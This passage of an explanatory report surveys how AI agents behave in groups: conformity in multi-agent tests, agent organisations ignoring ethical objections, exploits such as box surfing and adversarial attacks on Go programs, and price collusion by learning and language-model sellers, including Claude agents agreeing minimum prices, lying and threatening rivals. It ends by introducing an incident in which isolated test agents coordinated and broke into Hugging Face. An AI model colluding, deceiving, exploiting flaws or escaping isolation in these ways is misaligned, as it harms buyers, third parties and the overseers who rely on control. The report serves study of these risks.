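Asking a model why it changed its answer is a poor way to detect conformity. Weng and colleagues asked Qwen2 72B about 260 answers that had changed to match the group or to follow its earlier pattern. The model reported being influenced in seven cases, while Llama 3 70B did so in 160 of 254.

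Larger models were generally more independent. In tests by Weng and colleagues, Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters stayed correct under both trust and doubt on 19.6% of the questions it got right alone. With 72 billion parameters, it stayed correct on 57.6%. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, claims instead that large models reach almost total consensus and correct very few errors, while small ones stay more independent.

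The two findings may be compatible. Weng and colleagues used fixed answers from scripted agents, so only the model being tested changed in size. In a real group, the other agents get larger too, and the position paper argues that larger models give more persuasive reasons for their answers. A large model could resist a wrong answer given without reasons and still accept a well-argued one. All the models in BenchForm date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

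### Why less trust is not a cure

The obvious remedy for conformity is to make agents more sceptical. Anthropic ran two tests in 2026 that show why this can backfire.

In Anthropic's hidden-profile test, four agents discuss two options, such as job candidates or properties, and then vote for one. The facts they all know favour the wrong option, but facts known only to individual members should tip the decision to the right one. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17–36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent given all the facts scored close to 100%.

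The group had enough information, so the agents failed to share it or act on it. Most of the models did worse than a coin toss because the shared facts favored the wrong answer. Anthropic compares this with research on human groups, where people often fail to mention a fact that only they know, or stop pressing it once the others seem to agree.

In the lying-scout test, one agent makes 10 to 15 decisions about something it cannot see, such as which of two routes is faster. It relies on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate. Nobody warns the agent that a source may be unreliable, so it can discover the liar only by noticing that some reports contradict others. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5 remained about 85% accurate, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

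A simplified calculation shows why reducing one of these problems worsens the other. Suppose an agent has probability t of accepting a lone report that contradicts the others, whether it is true or a lie. The agent then rejects a true report, as in the hidden-profile test, with probability 1 − t and believes a lie with probability t. At t = 0.8, it misses 20% of decisive facts and believes 80% of lies. If it is more sceptical, with t = 0.2, it misses 80% of decisive facts and believes 20% of lies.

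An agent can reduce both errors only if it accepts true reports more often than false ones. If it accepts true ones with probability t₁ and false ones with probability t₀, the two error rates add up to

1 − (t₁ − t₀)

Only the gap between t₁ and t₀ lowers this total. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests that it is better at telling when to trust a report, not just more or less trusting. Anthropic argues that institutions help people with this. A court, for instance, gives less weight to a witness with something to gain, but still protects a lone witness against the majority. Agents usually have no lasting reputation to help others decide whether to believe them.

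### When a group ignores an objection

Agents can adopt one another's goals as well as mistakes, as some did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A group can also behave worse than one of its members would alone, even when no harmful goal spreads through it.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organisations of agents that had separate roles and a common goal. Ten tasks asked for a business proposal, each based on a case in which a US federal agency had penalised a company. One asked how a regional bank could increase its profits and market share, which the lender Countrywide Financial had tried to do through discriminatory lending. Two more tasks asked for software, one to recommend news articles and the other to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

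With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. A language model graded the proposals from 1 to 7, using a rubric based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics. They also refused more often, and a refusal got a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from organisations, gave the organisations' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' proposals 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 1.

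Dividing the work was one cause. An agent asked only for a financial projection did not consider who the plan might harm, whereas a single agent saw the whole problem. In the news task, single agents most often combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines. Organisations mostly used the language model without explicit safeguards.

Agents also ignored objections or failed to raise them. In the consulting tasks, agents that raised ethical concerns by email got no response, and their colleagues then stopped writing to them, so the final proposal came from the agents that had not objected. In one run of the news task, an agent designed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method, but approved the plan without mentioning the conflict.

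These failures resemble the hidden-profile result because in both cases someone in the group knows enough to prevent the mistake. Here, though, the knowledge concerns harm to other people, and the agents' goal gave them a reason to ignore it.

The gap depended heavily on the model and little on the organisation's structure, size or roles. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on a 0-to-1 scale fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in consulting and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. It did not shrink in the news task, because Opus 4.5 made single agents and organisations more careful by the same amount. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no general gap, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both as a single agent and in organisations, and organisations running on GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the required format.

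Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they designed the tasks to create tension between profit and ethics. They claim only that, in some realistic cases, a model follows its developer's principles when it works alone but not when it works in an organisation. The results support that claim, and the Opus 4.5 figures show that better training of a single model can sometimes fix the problem.

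### When groups do better, and what helps

Groups do better when a task divides into parts that agents can do separately. In the study by Kim, Gu and colleagues, one agent solved 34.9% of the financial tasks and a centralised team solved 63.1%. Team members could research regulation, company filings and business operations at the same time, and the lead agent combined their findings. In the Minecraft planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before, one agent solved 56.8% and the teams solved between 17.0% and 34.6%. Across all the benchmarks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

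Teams also tended to help less when one agent was already good at the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent's success rate reaches about 45%. That threshold applies to teams with a fixed budget. An operator who gives every agent a full budget may get more from a team, at a higher cost.

Having agents answer before they see one another's work prevents conformity in those first answers. In BenchForm, this would preserve the correct answers that models abandoned under wrong guidance, but it would also lose some useful corrections. When the six scripted agents gave the right answer, Qwen2 72B corrected its answers to 56.1% of the questions it had got wrong alone, and Llama 3.1 405B corrected 29.0% of its own wrong answers. An operator can keep the first and revised answers, but still needs a way to choose between them.

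Having agents answer separately would probably not solve the hidden-profile problem, because most agents begin with evidence that favours the wrong option. It would make more sense for each agent to list the facts that only it has before any agent states a preference. This proposal follows from how the test works, but Anthropic's results do not include a test of it.

Prompting has had mixed effects. When Weng and colleagues asked models to recheck their answers after seeing the group, Llama 3 70B lost fewer correct answers. Its rate fell from 44.4% to 22.8% in the trust condition and from 69.9% to 35.2% in the doubt condition. The same request made Qwen2 72B more likely to follow a wrong majority it had learned to trust, and its rate rose from 30.5% to 45.0%. Instructions to think independently helped both models, but the researchers warn that wording that helps a credulous model could make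 a suspicious one worse.

Mixing models has not reliably solved the problem either. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Centralised teams that combined strong and weak models scored 12.6 percentage points below teams that used only the strong model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, and most of that gain came from the stronger member.

The evidence for verification is stronger, though the benefit depends on what the checker does. Cemri and colleagues measured an improvement after adding a verification step, and the lead agents in centralised teams reduced several kinds of error. But simple forms of review did not close the ethics gap in the experiments by Shen and colleagues. Reviewers there tended to run existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own. The reviewer in the cabinet example had the same weakness. To catch the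 error, it would have needed the original data sheet and an instruction to check the figure against it.

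## What unforeseen strategies appear when agents are trained against one another?

The agents that sabotaged one another or gave in to a majority had fixed weights, and only their contexts changed. Unplanned behaviour can also arise earlier, when a developer trains agents together. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely.

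When an agent trains alone, its task limits what it can learn. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a solitaire game in which a player surrounds as much of an empty board as possible with black stones. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and after finding it the player has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the puzzle into Go, which people have studied for millennia.

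The second player makes such a difference because it learns too. Suppose agent A finds a strategy that beats agent B. B's old strategy now earns less, so training pushes B toward a counter-strategy, which changes which strategy is best for A. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges an *autocurriculum*. The designer specifies the rules and the reward but not the strategies the agents end up with.

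An autocurriculum does not always produce new strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, agents that keep adapting to one another can cycle through the same three moves forever. Training by *self-play*, where an agent plays against copies of itself, can also cycle. If the agent can no longer beat its older versions, strategies that had stopped working can succeed again. Developers therefore usually train the agent against a varied set of its past versions as well as the latest one.

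### Six stages of hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, describe an OpenAI experiment in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two ramps, three to nine movable boxes and randomly placed walls. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

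Each game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 40%, the seekers could not move and nobody earned a reward. At each later step, the hiders received 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The only other incentive was a penalty for straying too far outside the play area, so agents earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

| Stage | What the agents learned | Training games played by then |
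|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers follow | Early in training |
| Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers use a ramp to jump into the fort | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort | About 380 million |
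| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | After box surfing |

The researchers expected ramp defence to be the last stage, because it seemed to leave the seekers without any tools. They were surprised by box surfing, which relied on an oversight in the simulation that let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. An agent could therefore stand on a box, hold on to it, and move the box along with itself. Some hiders found another loophole and left the play area while using boxes as shields.

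None of the six stages could have come from one agent training alone, because hiding and seeking both require an opponent. Training against a fixed opponent would have produced some of the early stages. A hider could learn to build forts against a seeker that only chases, but it would have no reason to lock up the ramps. Ramp use, ramp defence, box surfing and surf defence are each a response to something the other team had already learned. To get box surfing from a single learning seeker, a designer would have had to foresee most of the sequence and program hiders that build forts and lock the ramps away.

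A solo test could still have revealed the flaw in the simulation, since a box moves under an agent whether or not anyone is hiding. But it is hard to give a lone agent a reason to try riding a box. Baker and colleagues trained other agents by rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations. These agents moved boxes most when the researchers defined "unfamiliar" by the boxes' positions alone, and far less when the definition covered everything the agents could observe.

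The hiders' reward was a poor guide to what they had learned. It kept falling even after they discovered surf defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. A smaller experiment could also have missed the later strategies. Fewer stages appeared when there were fewer random variations between games, and training runs that used much less experience for each update to the weights never converged.

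### How scarcity changed learned aggression

Hide-and-seek sets two teams against each other by design, but Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied agents that could do well without fighting. In a *sequential social dilemma*, agents have to learn a course of action that amounts to cooperating or defecting, rather than choosing between the two directly as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

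In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples, which are worth one point each and grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam that removes the other from the game for a while if it hits twice. Removing the other agent earns no points but leaves all the apples to the attacker.

After 40 million steps of training, agents used the beam more often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed a rival for longer. The reward for an apple was the same in every version. A developer who trained agents only where apples were plentiful would have seen little of the aggression that scarcity produced.

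To check that the game was a true dilemma, the researchers matched peaceful agents with aggressive ones and averaged their scores. Let R be an agent's payoff when both cooperate and P its payoff when both defect. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. The game is a social dilemma if

R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S

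If T > R, an agent can gain by exploiting a cooperator, which the researchers call greed. If P > S, an agent does better by defecting when the other defects, which they call fear. Both conditions held in most versions of Gathering that met the definition, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma.

A second game, Wolfpack, rewards two wolves more if they are close together when one catches the prey. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to larger networks being better at learning the harder skill in each game. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone. If they are right, greater ability does not by itself make agents more or less cooperative. The networks were tiny by present standards, though, with two hidden layers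 of 32 units each.

### A weak player that beats superhuman Go programs

In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how close real self-play comes to this. They froze a copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, and trained an attacker to beat it, without requiring the attacker to play good Go.

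The researchers' first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. When the researchers added a rule against premature passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a new match.

A second attacker found a different weakness: it led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. It won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo running 4,096 search steps per move, which the researchers estimate makes the program much stronger than the best human players. The unpatched KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when running 10 million search steps per move. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until one move before.

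The second attacker was so weak at ordinary Go that human amateurs could beat it. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned its strategy by studying its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The attacker also won 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other superhuman programs it had never trained against, where a player that loses to amateurs would be expected to win almost none.

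KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. An updated version won all 50 games against the old attacker at 32 search steps per move. The researchers then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 steps.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others by training new attackers against each.

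| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Defender's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| More training on ring positions (May 2024 version of KataGo) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different neural network design, the vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The nine rounds of training gave partial protection. A separately trained attacker won 81% of games when the resulting defender used 512 search steps per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused the weakness. An agent that only plays opponents with the same strength and way of reasoning may never explore the positions in which both are weak. The vision transformer's failure suggests that the usual network design, which processes the board through local patterns, was not the cause.

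They also found that defending against any fixed attack takes much less computing than finding it. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. The defences failed because they didn't generalise to new rings, even though, to a person, these were subtle variations on the old ones and no harder to defend against.

KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. Its strength against people and familiar programs did not predict how it would do against an opponent trained to beat it. Finding this out required only one frozen copy of KataGo and one learning attacker, rather than a population of agents.

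Researchers can also test agents with unfamiliar partners that aren't trying to beat them. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a set of social dilemmas, point to an earlier suite, Melting Pot, that does this. Such tests can miss weaknesses that the chosen partners don't expose. Testing KataGo against a hundred new opponents that all played sensible Go, for example, would probably have missed the ring.

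### Why laboratories train language models together

One reason to train agents against one another is a shortage of good problems. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) argues that the limited number and difficulty of human-written prompts hold language models back. In self-play, one role writes problems and another solves them. Some systems train only the solver, but *Search Self-play* (2025) trains both roles so that each can adapt to the other, and checks the answers against material from outside the model.

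Speed and quality are another reason to train agents together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) cites Claude Research, an Anthropic product that divides a question among several instances. The product outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test, while using 3.75 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process). Working in parallel also cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. Anthropic had specified by hand, in the prompts, what roles the instances would have and how many to start. Epoch AI predicted that laboratories would instead train models to make these decisions.

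Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an example of such training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, gives the reward for its lead agent as

r = r_perf + λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish

The first term rewards success at the task, the second rewards a real gain in speed from parallel work, and the third rewards having every helper finish its part. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training because otherwise the lead agent could collect reward by starting helpers it did not need. The developers could foresee this exploit, and their precaution does not show that Kimi's agents ever used it. According to the survey, Moonshot has published too little detail for anyone else to reproduce the training.

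More agents do not always mean faster work. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested models as leaders of agent teams and found that Kimi K2.5 ran the most helpers at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. The benchmark does not show whether training caused this difference between the models.

### Greed among trained language models

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models would avoid the greedy strategies that small networks had learned in previous experiments on social dilemmas. There was reason to hope so, because language models pick up human social norms in their earlier training.

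The researchers used three two-player games. The first was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the name removed and the actions relabelled A and B, so that models could not simply recall the right answer. In the second, players proposed how to divide hats, books and balls that each of them valued differently. In the third, players could exchange messages before dividing coins. The researchers trained each model to increase its own reward.

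In all three games, the average reward of several openly available models fell to the level that greedy players get. The trained agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger, overly cooperative OpenAI model that had not had this training. The exploitation arose because each model learned to increase its own reward while the other did the same, even though nobody had rewarded exploitation directly.

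A change to the learning rule prevented this. Standard training strengthens an action according to its *advantage*, which is how much better the result was than expected. Write A₁(t) for the advantage to agent 1 at step t and A₂(t) for the advantage to agent 2. The researchers adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which replaces A₁(t) in agent 1's training with

A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

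The sum covers all earlier steps k, with less weight on older steps as set by γ, and β sets the strength of the extra term. If agent 1 has recently done well, the sum is positive, and training favours actions that also help agent 2. If agent 1 has done badly, the sum is negative, and training favours actions that hurt agent 2. The result resembles tit-for-tat, where a player responds to cooperation by cooperating and punishes defection.

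Agents trained this way earned more together and still resisted exploitation, even when a greedy agent trained against a frozen copy of them. So training models together doesn't have to make them greedy. But the method requires access to the other agents' rewards during training, which is easy within one laboratory and much harder between competing companies.

*Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, a forum post whose author does not endorse every claim in it, suggests that competition among humans may have produced deception and the desire for power. Agents trained against one another might acquire similar traits, and later training on ordinary tasks might not remove them. A reader objected that honesty also evolved among competing humans. The experiments by Piche and colleagues give both sides some support, since the same games produced greed under one learning rule and reciprocity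 under another.

What agents learn in a game may also spread to other work. *MARSHAL* (2025) reports that models trained by self-play in two-player strategy games did better in general multi-agent systems. If useful skills carry over, unwanted habits might too. OpenAI says that multi-agent training generalised into unauthorised communication among its agents in the Hugging Face incident.

### What carries over to deployed models

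Box surfing relied on a flaw in the simulation and would not work with a real box. But language-model agents mostly act in software, which has flaws of its own. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), language models wrote programs to play social dilemmas and revised them after feedback. An adversarial analysis found that such programs could exploit parts of the game's internal state that they could change. Standard reinforcement learning prevents this by letting agents affect the game only through a fixed set of actions. An agent that writes and runs its own code may not be restricted in this way.

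A more serious objection is that the rewards were simple. Hide-and-seek agents were rewarded for one thing, whereas developers train a commercial model on many tasks and also train it to behave well. Piche and colleagues showed that models can lose cooperative habits when they are later trained on a game that rewards greed. They did not test whether the same happens when such games are a small part of a much larger training mix.

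The biggest difference is that most deployed models have fixed weights, so two deployed instances cannot train each other through six stages of strategy. They can adapt within a context, as Anthropic's agents did when they turned to sabotage, but a new instance starts without that experience unless it can read notes the others left. Some deployed systems, including some pricing software, do keep learning.

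A strategy learned in training can reappear in use even when the model's weights are fixed. Fixed weights also help attackers, who can keep trying until something works. Every copy has the same weakness until the developer retrains the model. Wang and colleagues assumed a frozen opponent because companies commonly deploy models that way. The Go attackers could query KataGo's network about any position, which the provider of a commercial model might limit. A person could still use the finished attack without that access.

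When a developer retrains the model, the contest resumes at a slower pace. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks to its training data, and the researchers then trained another attacker that beat the May version. The percentages from Go are a poor guide to how often a language model would fail, but its developer and the people trying to exploit it can go through a similar exchange over successive releases. Testing each release against known attacks would not show whether it is safe. After nine rounds of training, the defender built by Tseng and colleagues could beat all the earlier attackers in its series but still lost to new ones.

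## Do competing AI sellers raise prices together without being told to?

Pricing is one area where programs that adapt to one another are already in use outside the laboratory, so the evidence includes real prices as well as experiments. Economic theory also gives a clear benchmark for the prices that competition should produce.

The benchmark comes from the *Bertrand game*, in which each seller sets a price and buyers choose the cheapest seller. Suppose two sellers each pay 10 for an item, and 100 buyers a day will pay up to 20 for it. If the sellers charge the same price, they split the buyers equally.

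| Seller A's price | Seller B's price | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.00 | 20.00 | 500 | 500 |
| 19.99 | 20.00 | 999 | 0 |
| 19.99 | 19.98 | 0 | 998 |
| 10.01 | 10.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When both sellers charge 20, either can almost double its profit by cutting its price by a cent. The other then has a reason to cut further, and the price should fall to about 10, where neither earns much and both are worse off than at 20.

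Repetition changes the incentives. Suppose each seller expects that a price cut today will bring the price down to 10.01 for good. Cutting then earns 999 once and almost nothing afterwards, while holding at 20 earns 500 every day. If a seller values tomorrow's profit at δ times today's, holding pays when

500 / (1 − δ) ≥ 999 + 0.50 · δ / (1 − δ)

which is true when δ is at least about one half. Software that changes prices several times a day should meet that condition easily. The sellers don't have to talk to each other, because each only has to expect that the other will answer a price cut. Economists call this *tacit collusion*.

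### Simple programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs would discover this by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with an estimate, Q, of the long-run value of charging each price in each situation. After charging price a in situation s and earning profit π, it updates one entry:

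new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · (best Q in the next situation)]

Here α sets how much weight new experience gets. In the main version, two sellers chose among 15 prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so each table had 3,375 entries. The programs experimented with random prices, but less often over time. They could not communicate and began with no knowledge of the market. The products differed slightly, so a price cut won only some of the rival's customers.

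The researchers measured the result by

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means the sellers earn what they would under competition, and a Δ of 1 means they earn as much as if one company owned them all. In the invented market, two sellers charging 15 would have a Δ of about 0.5. Calvano and colleagues found values between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of learning settings. In the setting they examined most closely, Δ was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

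To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, then let it return to its own strategy. The rival cut its price in response, and prices usually took five to seven periods to recover. In more than 95% of cases, this punishment made the original cut unprofitable. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not punish a price cut, made only modest extra profits.

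### German petrol stations

The main field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations did not announce when they adopted the software, so the researchers had to infer this from the stations' behaviour.

Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, describe the method in an earlier summary, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team looked for abrupt changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in summer 2017.

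Stations that bought the software might have been heading for higher margins anyway, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. Head offices may help their stations pay for new technology, and the method works if they don't base that help on conditions at a particular station.

Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. According to the 2023 summary, adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average, and in these small markets, margins rose by almost 40% where every station adopted, compared with markets where none did.

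If the software had just predicted demand better, it should have helped stations without competitors too. The researchers also found that, in markets where every station adopted the software, stations became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but not more likely to follow a price rise. The immediate cuts resemble the punishment that the Q-learning programs learned.

The data do not show whether competing stations bought the same software, which matters because a shared supplier can make coordination easier. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) argues that algorithms with similar training data or underlying models make correlated predictions, so each firm is less uncertain about its competitors' prices. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software firms or petrol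 brands.

### What a test of one seller would show

The petrol stations are the clearest case of an effect that a test of one instance misses. Someone who installed the software at one station in each small market would have seen no rise in margins, and a small rollout could miss the effect for the same reason.

In the invented market, for example, if a tester gives a pricing program a rival that always charges 20, the most profitable price is 19.99, and the program looks like a keen competitor. With no rival, the program should charge 20, but so should any seller without competition. Charging 20 next to a competitor makes more money than undercutting only when the competitor reacts.

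Calvano and colleagues found direct evidence that the high prices depended on which programs were paired. When they matched trained programs with new partners, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%. As the new pairs adapted, it rose again in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

A tester could also script a rival that cuts its price and see how the program responds. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators run such simulations and flag programs that punish price cuts to keep prices high. This would detect punishment, but a program that responds to a price cut by lowering its own price may just be competing. The test is much more informative if it also shows where prices settle when several such programs sell against each other.

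### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language-model agents in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales, and its instructions were to maximise long-term profit. The instructions did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars, or that the competitor was also a computer program. The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level.

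Small differences in the wording of the instructions had a large effect. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both, but the first version brought profits close to those of a monopoly.

Agents with the first version also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with ones from another session that warned against price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than asking a model to explain its prices, because the researchers changed the reasoning and observed the result.

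Anthropic ran a Bertrand game in 2026 with three to eight agents. Each bought stock at a price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication, and the agents used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but identical prices alone don't show it, because fierce competition would also lead sellers with the same costs to the same price. Judging whether they colluded requires knowing how far above 10 the prices settled, and Anthropic did not publish that figure.

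Claude models have also formed illegal cartels in a less restricted setting, Anderson reports. In Vending-Bench Arena, a benchmark in which models run competing vending-machine businesses, they also lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to two kinds of training, one specific to business tasks and one meant to make Claude resistant to hostile agents. When it left both out of Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared.

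Training can therefore produce or prevent this conduct, as it did with greed in the experiments by Piche and colleagues. But models without such training can also fail to price competitively. The agents studied by Fish and colleagues ran on ordinary commercial models and kept prices high without forming a cartel.

### Small markets, slow learning and identical sellers

Most of these markets have very few sellers, and theory predicts that collusion gets harder as the number grows. With n sellers in the invented market, each earns 1,000/n a day at a price of 20, and a seller that undercuts the rest takes nearly all of the 1,000. Keeping the price at 20 is then at least as profitable as undercutting only if δ is at least about 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.875 for eight and 0.99 for a hundred.

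The decline from 85% to 56% in the experiments by Calvano and colleagues fits this prediction. Δ also fell below 60% when one seller entered and left the market at random, and undercutting was then profitable in a sizeable share of cases. None of these experiments supports a claim about an online marketplace with hundreds of sellers, but many real markets are small, including the German ones where margins rose.

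Slow learning was a good objection to the early experiments with Q-learning programs, but it is much weaker against language models. At a typical setting, the Q-learning programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take years even if each period lasted a few minutes. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, notes that the language-model agents in the study by Fish and colleagues reached high prices within a few dozen periods, and Anthropic's agents needed only three rounds to agree on a minimum.

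Identical models might also settle on the same price more easily, since copies tend to choose alike. Lee tested this with four sellers running on the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, set to do as little reasoning as possible. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods, with no communication between sellers.

| Four sellers running on | Share of the possible gain from collusion (Δ) |
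|---|---|
| Claude | 79% |
| Gemini | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 24% |
| GPT | None |

The GPT sellers drifted above even the monopoly price and lost customers, so their profits were low. Δ measures sellers' profit gains, so a low Δ does not always mean that buyers pay low prices.

Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets with four copies of one model, though the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average same-model market. Adding Gemini tended to increase collusion and adding Claude tended to reduce it, even though four Claude sellers were the most collusive group. A model's behaviour among its own copies was therefore a poor predictor of its effect on a mixed market.

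Fish and colleagues also found high prices when sellers used different pricing agents and when they used GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning, so the effect isn't limited to copies or to weak models. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026) found about as much collusion between models from different providers as between copies, in a market where sellers choose quantities instead of prices. Telling the agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, but enforcement from outside the models did.

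Field evidence about language models is still missing. Fish and colleagues mention that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, but nobody has yet measured the effects of such tools in a real market, as Assad and colleagues did for pricing algorithms at petrol stations.

### Whether high prices amount to collusion

Economists disagree about what to call these results. Calvano and colleagues reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts. Fish and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without anyone having designed them to.

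The narrower definition excludes sellers that charge too much because they have learned badly. Lee cites several studies showing that programs that experiment too little can appear to collude. Calvano and colleagues checked for this by calculating how much more a program could have earned against its rival's final strategy. In their main setting, programs earned on average only 0.2% less than they could have, so they were not simply making mistakes.

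The evidence on language models is less clear. Fish and colleagues found that their agents responded to a rival's low price with low prices of their own for several periods, which is consistent with punishment. But in Lee's experiment, Gemini responded to new price cuts only about one time in five once a market had settled. Its rivals charged a few cents less and earned more. Buyers still had to pay Gemini's high prices, even though those prices are hard to describe as a strategy backed by punishment.

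Prices can also rise without punishment or poor learning. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) use a theoretical model to show that if one firm gets faster pricing software than its rivals, all of them can end up charging more, even though each is doing the best it can for itself.

The distinction affects what regulators can do, because competition law generally requires an agreement. Clark and Ershov write that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not break the law in most countries, even if prices rise as a result. The minimum prices that Anthropic's agents negotiated look much more like an agreement, but it is unsettled who would be liable for an agreement that no person intended.

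## How did isolated test runs become a coordinated group in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a very large number of single-instance tests at once. The agents were never supposed to interact, but some of them found one another, organised themselves and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.
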